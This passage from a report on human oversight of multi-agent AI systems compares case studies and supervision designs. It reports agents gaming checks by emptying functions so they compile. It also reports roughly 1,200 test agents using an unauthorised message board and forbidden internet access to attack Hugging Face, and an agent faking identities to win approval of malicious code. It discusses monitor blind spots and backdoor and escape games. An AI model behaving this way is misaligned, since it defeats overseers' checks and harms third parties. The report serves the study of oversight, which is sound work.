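Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Sumner read over. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the workflows and read their output. When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the instructions that had produced it, so he didn't have to correct the same mistake by hand in hundreds of places.

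Sumner first intervened about two minutes into the full run, when agents began undoing each other's unsaved work. Later, he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, and agents started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing both within hours. He doesn't say how many times he intervened in total.

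Reading the code could not, by itself, have settled whether the port worked. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, the million lines that the port added would take 2,000 hours to read, or about a working year. Bun's test suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux alone, and it could run again after every round of changes. A test also runs a function and compares the result with the right answer, so nobody has to work out from the code what the function will do.

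The tests also existed before the agents wrote any Rust, so the agents weren't being judged by tests they had written themselves. Because the tests were in TypeScript, not the language of either version of Bun, the same ones worked for both. A failed test showed the agents where to look next. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Before merging the code, Sumner himself checked that the tests were really running, tried various commands and read a lot of the new code alongside the old.

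Sumner lists 19 known regressions that still got through, meaning things that worked before the port and broke because of it. He says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside a safety check also updated a list of files. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get. A person comparing the Zig and Rust code would probably have missed this because the two hardly differ.

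In another case, an agent set a limit to 64 and added a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase of the work. Nobody replaced it before the merge, so Bun could track only about 270,000 file names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects needed more. Neither the reviewing agents nor the tests brought the comment to anyone's attention in time, a small filtering loss in a project with unusually careful supervision.

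The 19 regressions are only those found so far. The 128 bugs that the new version fixes are better evidence of what the test suite can miss, because they are reproducible in the last Zig version, which Bun's developers had tested with the same suite. Passing the suite meant that the new program matched the old one in the behavior the tests checked, including some behavior that was wrong.

Sumner's team kept looking for faults after the merge. They had an AI tool review the code's security 11 times, and they tested Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, the parser tests had led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of the program. The switch shows that the port was in wide use, but it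 is little evidence of how many faults remained.

The supervisor's experience probably also mattered. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by hand and had once translated another large program between languages without AI. He had the practical knowledge that Bainbridge thought monitors would gradually lose.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

In August 2026, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any moment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* takes the figure from a post the company published in September. Mint doesn't break it down by layer, so the agents could have formed a few deep hierarchies or thousands of shallow ones, or mostly worked alone.

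Software does most of the monitoring. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. If all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. That is more than twice the rate assumed earlier for the tree with 625 workers, though a "decision" may be smaller than a consequential action.

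A second system examines the agents' actions after they occur. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

The published numbers aren't enough to establish whether these 50 cases are the right ones for people to see. If one in 1,000 of the flagged transcripts that never reach a person contained something a person should know about, there would be about 100 of these a week, twice as many as all the cases that people see. A catch rate based on planted faults would help to settle the question, but Mint reports none. Like a high approval rate, the low rate of blocked actions is ambiguous. It could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

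Fifty cases a week is also well below what people could handle. Even at two hours each, they would take 100 hours, less than three full-time jobs. The number of cases that reach people may therefore depend more on how the software ranks them than on how much people can read.

Individual employees presumably also supervise the agents they launch, but it is unclear how closely. Anthropic's main figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the term comes from a six-level scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and AI can do most of the task.

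The level's definition thus includes supervision, but the 26% figure doesn't measure whether the supervisor read anything or would have noticed a fault. Anthropic based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. Such records can show that someone assigned a task and accepted the result, but they are a poor guide to how carefully that person examined it.

In an earlier survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between none and a fifth of their work, and that using Claude generally involved active supervision. These were self-reports, and their habits may well have changed since. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company. That creates pressure to review less, review more quickly or have software do it.

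### Eight weeks from the first sign

In the fourth case, the agents formed a group that nobody supervised, because those responsible didn't know it existed. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in July 2026, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

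OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates on which people learned of it.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, which happens to erase the message board; tests resume and agents start a new board |
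| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI realised almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. OpenAI made the connection when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

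About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and that realisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The May observation was also lost to filtering, in this case among people. It had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage, so they repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been doing.

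These agents weren't supposed to communicate at all, so a single message would have been reason enough to stop the tests, provided it reached someone who knew the rule and could act on it. The volume of messages was therefore not the main obstacle, although reading all 70,000 at 30 seconds each would have taken more than 580 hours.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Even in an investigation after the event, with most of the record available, people depended on agents' reports of what other agents had done.

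### How the cases compare

| | Agents | Layers | What people looked at | When they stepped in | How faults came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Hundreds at once | Planners, sub-planners, workers, plus a judge | Instructions beforehand, the browser afterwards | Not during the week | Outsiders looked at the project and ran the browser |
| Bun | Up to 64 at once | One, under scripts | Samples of output and code, reviewers' findings, test results | Repeatedly, mostly by changing instructions | Compiler, reviewing agents, tests, later use |
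| Anthropic's platform | About 30,000 at once | Not reported | About 50 escalated cases a week, plus employees' own supervision | Not reported | Automated monitors |
| OpenAI's tests | About 1,200 on the message board | None intended | An outage and a security alert | 5 July and 19 July | Alert at OpenAI, disclosure by Hugging Face |

Of the four cases, only Cursor's browser clearly used a hierarchy of several layers, and nobody supervised it while it ran. The best-documented supervision comes from Bun, which had little hierarchy. The cases therefore can't show how a person copes with reports from a deep hierarchy. They do suggest that the number of agents matters less than whether someone has a dependable way to notice problems. Even a thousand agents breaking a clear rule are easy to judge once somebody sees them, but a wrong number left by one agent in a million lines of code can be hard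 to find.

Tests are probably a large part of why Bun ended up in everyday use and the browser didn't, but the projects also differed in other ways. Sumner had a newer model and stayed with the work throughout. His agents also had a complete working program to copy, while Cursor's had to build one from scratch.

### Supervising results without reading the work

The Bun case is the strongest counterexample to the argument that the principal lacks control. Its agents produced far more than one person could review, but that person could still use tests to find out whether most of it worked. Test results are close to what Aghion and Tirole call "hard" information, and testing avoids the decline in attention that affects human reviewers after the first half hour.

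A check like this works only if someone can say in advance what a right answer looks like, which is easy for a program that must behave like an existing one and hard for a legal opinion or a research plan. The agents also must not be able to weaken the check, and the principal has to know that it actually ran, which is why Sumner made sure that no tests had been skipped.

Agents can also pass a check without doing the intended work. The Bun agents that emptied out functions satisfied the instruction they were given, because an empty function compiles. The test suite would have caught the problem later, since empty functions give wrong answers. If compiling had been the last check, the agents would have passed it with a program that did very little.

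Even a good check of the finished product misses harms that don't appear in it. OpenAI's tests were scored automatically on whether an agent had produced the required answer, so the score couldn't show what the agent had done to another company's systems on the way. In the web shop example, tests could confirm that customers can log in and pay without detecting that a subagent had copied the customer database to an outside service while investigating a fault. To catch this kind of harm, a person or a program has to watch the agents' actions, as Anthropic's monitors do.

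A check made after the agents finish can keep bad code out of a product, but it can't recall an email they sent or restore a database they deleted if there is no backup.

Other harms are in the product, but where nobody thought to look. Bun's tests didn't include a project with more than 270,000 file names. Rust's compiler doesn't fully check the parts of a program that are marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new Bun. Security flaws are particularly likely to go undetected, because attackers look for inputs that the developers' tests don't cover. Code can also pass every test but be too hard to understand for people to maintain, although Sumner says the new code feels much like the old to his team.

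Finally, a check can't show whether the task was worth doing or whether the instructions reflected what the principal cared about. If the root agent never mentions that schools will use the shop, the agents below it won't think to test for what schools need.

### Who wrote the accounts

Most of what is known about these deployments comes from the companies that ran them. Lin works at Cursor, which sells coding agents, and Sumner works at Anthropic, whose model he used. Anthropic chose which figures to release about its own platform. The accounts may still be accurate, and both engineers describe mistakes in some detail, though mostly ones they later fixed.

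Companies are also more likely to write about a project that worked than about one that failed. If ten others had tried something like Sumner's port and given up after a week, few outsiders would have heard about them. Four cases can show that a kind of supervision is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

The OpenAI case, by contrast, became public because it harmed another company, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. A similar failure that stayed within one company's systems might never have become public. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They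 also admit that some of their editing decisions took account of the risk that developers might stop inviting outside researchers.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measurements, some of them meant to show whether oversight is keeping up as AI does more of the research. Anthropic plans to publish its own figures regularly. It also intends to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. With that access, the evaluators could randomly sample the transcripts that never reach a person and count how many should have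 been sent to one.

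## Ways to make supervision fit human limits

A principal who can't read everything can still decide what to read, when to read it and which actions must wait for approval. At least eight designs support this, but no published experiment seems to have tested any of them with a person above two or more layers of agents. The evidence comes from studies of people overseeing single agents and of models delegating to other models, and from older research on automation.

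### Settling plans and permissions before the start

The principal's reading speed matters least before the agents start, because there is no output to read yet. People also seem more willing to object at this stage, judging by the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users send back. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets where AI agents trade with one another, recommends setting guardrails in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and real-time human oversight will often be impossible.

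*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes two rules that would apply at every layer of a tree. Under *contract-first decomposition*, an agent may delegate a task only if someone or something can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent has to keep splitting the task until each piece can be checked, for example by an automated test. Under *privilege attenuation*, a delegating agent may pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. In the web shop, the root agent might have permission to change code, the login reviewer only to read the login code, and each verifier only to run one test on a copy of the shop. A verifier that makes a mistake then couldn't damage the customer database, even if the developer isn't paying attention.

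Permission limits work as well at the end of the day as at the start, which is their main advantage over methods that rely on a person reading. But they apply to single actions and can miss harmful combinations, as when the agent in Hossain and colleagues' study copied raw invoices into a file for an approved auditor. Splitting a task into checkable pieces has a similar weakness, because pieces that each pass their tests can interact in ways that make the shop unsafe. A plan describes only what the agents should do, so the principal still has to check whether they did it.

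Some permissions affect supervision itself. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a person to approve malicious code. Tony Garcia, who runs technology and security at the financial infrastructure company Infineo, told TechTarget that in a large organisation a made-up name may be enough to get something approved. He thinks companies may need proof that a person is present, such as a thumbprint or a hardware key.

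### Fewer agents and fewer layers

Limiting the size of the tree reduces both overload and filtering loss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term *span of control* from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. It calls for research into how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, and predicts that the number will vary with the domain, the task's complexity and the importance of avoiding errors.

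Removing layers can let more faults reach the principal, but it also increases the principal's load unless each layer filters more heavily. The earlier tree of 625 workers had four reporting layers. It could have two if the root agent and each agent below it had 25 subagents instead of five. If each layer still passed on 90% of the faults it received, 81% would reach the principal instead of 66%. But if each layer also still passed on a fifth of all items, the principal would receive 500 items an hour instead of 20. To keep the load at 20, each layer could pass on only 4% of items, and an agent that discards 96% of what it sees may not keep 90% of the faults.

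Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that software agents can communicate very quickly. One coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly, so agents may need fewer layers than a human organisation. However, a coordinator can become a bottleneck, and Cursor's agents made little progress without a hierarchy.

Limiting the scope of a job may be easier than removing layers of agents. The developer could run the login, database and payment reviews one at a time and check each before starting the next. This would take longer, but a mistaken assumption in the first review would be less likely to spread to the others. Sumner's trial run on three of Bun's files served a similar purpose, though we can't tell from his account how much it contributed to the result.

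### Asking a person before anything irreversible

A principal who has time for only a few decisions should make the ones where a mistake would be hardest to repair. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes letting a system automatically hand a failed subtask to another agent if the subtask's effects are reversible. If the task is critical and its effects are irreversible, the system would have to stop or escalate to a person. Agents could therefore draft an email freely but would need approval to send it.

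Garcia uses nearly the same rule, separating "what can be unwound versus what can't". He wants a person involved wherever an agent can order or ship goods. He mentions a fast-food chain whose ordering agent let students ask for 18,000 cups of water.

Such a rule can reduce the load a lot. At the rate assumed earlier, the 20 subagents that Claude Code runs at once by default would take 400 actions an hour. If one in 50 of these were irreversible, the principal would have eight decisions to make each hour. At six minutes each, they would take 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour. That is possible, but operators in several studies began to perform much worse at 70%.

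People seem to pay more attention when the stakes are higher, judging by Salerno and colleagues' survey and Yan's experiment. But neither study tested whether people catch more faults when they see only the serious requests.

The rule also depends on something classifying each action correctly. The command "make clean && make" looks reversible, but it isn't if the build script deletes data. Copying customer records to an outside service changes nothing in the shop's database, but nobody can take the records back. A reversible change also may not stay reversible, since an edit that takes a minute to undo today could take a week once other agents have built on it. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time.

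### Reports with fixed fields

Free-form summaries let agents drop or soften an unresolved problem. A stricter format could require every report to include certain fields and every layer to copy them unchanged. In the web shop, the fields might read:

- What has to wait: opening the shop.
- Why: the login is safe only while one administrator setting stays on, and nobody has locked it.
- Who can resolve this: the developer.
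- What may continue: tests on a copy of the shop.
- Evidence: a link to the verifier's test and the part of the record that explains it.

The first four correspond to the fields that Sun and colleagues restored. With those fields restored, their executor never chose the forbidden action. The agent should also write the report from the record instead of an earlier summary. In Liu's main comparison, doing this recovered most of the lost performance. Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence from people, who approved fewer unsafe requests when given a correct statement of the consequences from a trusted record.

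In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, when agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and writes a cryptographically signed summary of C's performance. A monitors only B's ability to monitor C, and a trusted third party can certify B's methods. The framework's sample report lists a completed subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time. The signature proves that B wrote the report and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the report is true. The score also doesn't show whether the missing 0.13 reflects a spelling mistake or a security flaw that exposes the customer database.

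A link from a claim to its source lets the principal, or a program, check the claim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions to find where they differ. This would catch a report that the tests passed when no test had run, but not a true report that omits something important.

Fixed fields can't cover a problem that nobody anticipated, such as the unexplained delay at login. An agent may also write "none" without checking, so the format should distinguish "none found" from "not checked". Reading the full records of its subagents would fill a parent agent's context window. A separate agent could write the report instead, at extra cost. Principals may not read the fields on the hundredth report as carefully as on the first.

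### A judgement before the answer

A well-written report can still bias the principal by giving them the conclusion first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This also leaves evidence of what they thought. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing*, because they make people think at the moment of decision.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting a simulated AI's advice in an experiment with 199 people. Some had to make a decision before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking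 benefited more than others. In Skitka's second experiment, by contrast, displaying the word "Verify" made no measurable difference, so requiring people to take an extra step may work better than reminding them to be careful.

The principal of an agent hierarchy can't easily judge work they haven't seen, but they could write down beforehand what they expect and what would make them stop. If the web shop's developer expects at least one weakness in the payment code, a summary that reports none gives them a reason to open that reviewer's record. They could also look at the finished change before reading the agents' description of it, as the reviewing agents did in the Bun project.

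Spending an extra two minutes on each of 20 items an hour would take up 40 minutes of that hour, so the method suits a few important decisions. People might also start typing the same answer every time. Buçinca and colleagues studied people who received advice on individual decisions, not people who had delegated a whole job.

### Faults planted on purpose

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tell the screener whether they caught them. Overseers of AI agents could be tested the same way, with planted dangerous commands or false claims in a report. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one should get a break, different work or retraining. They would also test agents, for instance by asking one to summarize a deliberately deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't.

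Planted faults are useful mainly because they measure a reviewer's catch rate, which approval rates and confidence ratings don't. The measurement is fairly rough at first. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted faults, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. At one planted fault a day, collecting that much data would take ten working weeks.

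Planted faults might also keep people alert by making faults less rare. In the earlier example where one action in 10,000 was faulty, only 0.19% of the flagged items were real faults. Replacing one flagged item in 50 with a planted fault would raise the share of faults to about 2.2%. In the threshold model from the section on alert fatigue, with $d' = 2$ and both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the best threshold would fall from 4.1 to 2.9, and the reviewer's catch rate would rise from about 2% to 18%. This is only a calculation, and it assumes that reviewers adjust fully to the planted faults, but it shows that the method could improve the detection of real faults as well as measure it.

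Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers, and planted faults make feedback possible because someone already knows the right answer. But reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults, or assume that an alarming command is only a test. Someone also has to make sure that approving a planted fault does no harm, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

The scores measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the scores to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to care more about the planted faults than the real ones.

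### Opening 300 records at random

Every method so far depends on what reaches the principal. To find faults that the agents never escalated, someone has to look at records that nobody flagged. If a share $p$ of the records contains a certain fault, the probability that a random sample of $n$ records includes at least one case is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that every record in the sample is free of it.

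| How common the fault is | Chance that 300 random records include it | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 record in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 record in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| A single record among 100,000 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

(The last row treats the fault as a single event, so the chance is simply the share of records in the sample.)

Random audits are therefore good at finding faults that recur. If an agent misreports its tests in 1% of jobs, checking 300 random records will probably reveal it, and the principal can then correct the instructions for every later job. If someone checked 300 new records a week, they would have a 95% chance of finding even a one-in-1,000 fault within ten weeks. But an audit is almost useless against a single disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, and it usually comes too late to prevent the damage.

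An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of records, assuming the auditor recognises the fault on sight. If the auditor overlooks half of the cases, the chance falls to 78%. Reading 300 records takes 30 hours at six minutes each, and agents' records can be far too long to read in six minutes.

Concentrating the audit on risky work helps. Suppose only 2,000 of 100,000 records involve live customer data, and one of those 2,000 contains a fault. A sample of 300 drawn at random from the 2,000 has a 15% chance of including it, 50 times the chance if the sample were drawn from all 100,000. But this approach will miss faults in records that nobody considered risky, so a principal could reserve part of the sample for records that look harmless.

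### Reviewers that don't get tired

Automated reviewers can check every action and leave only some cases to a person, which addresses overload and fatigue. They did better than people in at least one direct comparison, where Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and its testers refused 13.6%.

Garcia describes to TechTarget a more elaborate arrangement in which one agent writes code, another audits it, and a third, running on a different model, looks for security flaws without being told that an agent wrote the code. His company's agents can propose dozens of code changes a day. He is building reviewers that select what a person should look at and suggest whom to call or which questions to ask, instead of giving that person another item to approve. He doesn't report what share of problems the reviewing agents catch.

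An AI reviewer built on a model similar to the agents' may share their blind spots and approve their mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that too little diversity among agents makes their failures more correlated.

Defenders of automated review can reply that the reviewer only has to be better than a tired person. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of ordinary faults but none in the blind spot it shares with the agents. By Anthropic's figures, the blind spot would have to contain about 85% of all faults before the reviewer caught as few faults as the testers did.

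This reply is convincing if the automated reviewer is compared with a person who clicks through prompts, but it doesn't show that the reviewer is good enough to replace careful review of serious decisions. The 89% also comes from commands that researchers planted, and the result could be worse for faults that agents make because they don't recognise them as faults. Shared blind spots are a further problem, because a model may approve the same harmful change in every project it reviews, while a tired person misses faults more or less at random.

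People would not necessarily catch what an automated check misses, since Anthropic's testers rarely did. A reviewer running on a different model might catch more, though different models can also share weaknesses. People would probably be more useful auditing a random sample of what the automated reviewers let through than approving cases the reviewers have already flagged.

### Overseers of overseers

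If automated reviewers oversee the agents, a person or another system has to oversee the reviewers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied one version of this arrangement, called *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, and so on.

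They first measured single steps by having language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%. Engels and colleagues then worked out how skill in each game rises with a model's general ability, measured by ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots. They used this to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed if the final model were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

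| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to find the one player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These figures are for the number of steps that works best in each game. The Debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

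Adding steps helps only when the game favours the Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. If neither role has an advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed 6% of the time. If the rules give the Guard a 400-point advantage, the figures are 50% for one step and 58% for two. Extra layers of review can therefore make supervision worse if each reviewer has a hard job and all of them have to succeed.

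In three of the four games, the Guards gained more from better models than the Houdinis did. The exception was Backdoor Code, where the Houdinis gained more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Stronger Houdinis were no better at hiding a working backdoor. These results suggest choosing checks that become easier for the reviewer as models improve, though such checks may not exist for every kind of work.

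Every player in these experiments was a model, and the models playing the Houdini were following instructions, not acting on deceptive tendencies learned in training. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that the steps are independent. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The results also concern opponents that are trying to win, whereas most faults in an agent hierarchy are probably ordinary mistakes. A principal therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how many faults a chain of reviewers would miss, but they are a good reason not to assume that a chain is safe just because each link looks reasonable.

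### What governance proposals ask of the person at the top

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine many of these designs into larger systems of rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* addresses the risk that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general AI without anyone noticing. It proposes that agents work in a controlled market with four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. No layer would be enough alone, but together they could be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

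The paper proposes that a person verify outputs such as payments or messages before they affect the outside world. Trained and certified overseers from several independent bodies would investigate incidents and intervene. Each agent would also have a verified legal owner who is answerable for it. People other than the one who launched the agents could then stop them. This helps because the person who launched them wants the work finished, which conflicts with looking for reasons to halt it.

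The paper also acknowledges that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it, and that there could be too much for humans to verify in practice. It describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed in practice, so nobody has yet tried the overseers' role in this form.

Under *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the principal would mainly oversee how the root agent supervises the other agents. They would also receive escalations, approve some high-stakes permissions and decide matters of preference, such as whether a logo is appealing. The paper notes that the effort of checking long reasoning and switching between tasks makes it harder for people to detect errors. *AESP* (2026), which applies the framework to a protocol for agents' financial transactions, points out that *Intelligent AI Delegation* left implementation for future work. Whether a person can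 judge how well an agent monitors other agents is thus an open question.

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with a report on managing the risks of agents. The report acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with support from batch reviews and AI assistance. If agents delegate to subagents, it recommends that whoever operates the orchestration layer maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain. The report describes governing multi-agent systems as a pressing challenge and doesn't present a test of this oversight role.

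The Singapore consensus would also let agents earn more freedom by demonstrating reliability. That is sensible for common faults, but a good record is weak evidence that an agent is free of rare ones. An agent that fails in 1% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of succeeding at 300 in a row, and one that fails in 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Most of the eight designs assume that one organisation controls the whole tree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from one where several organisations agree on common rules and another where agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If a subagent hires another company's agent, the principal may be unable to limit how far the hired agent delegates, plant faults in its reports or inspect its record. The principal may have to rely on a signed summary from a company whose interests differ from their own.
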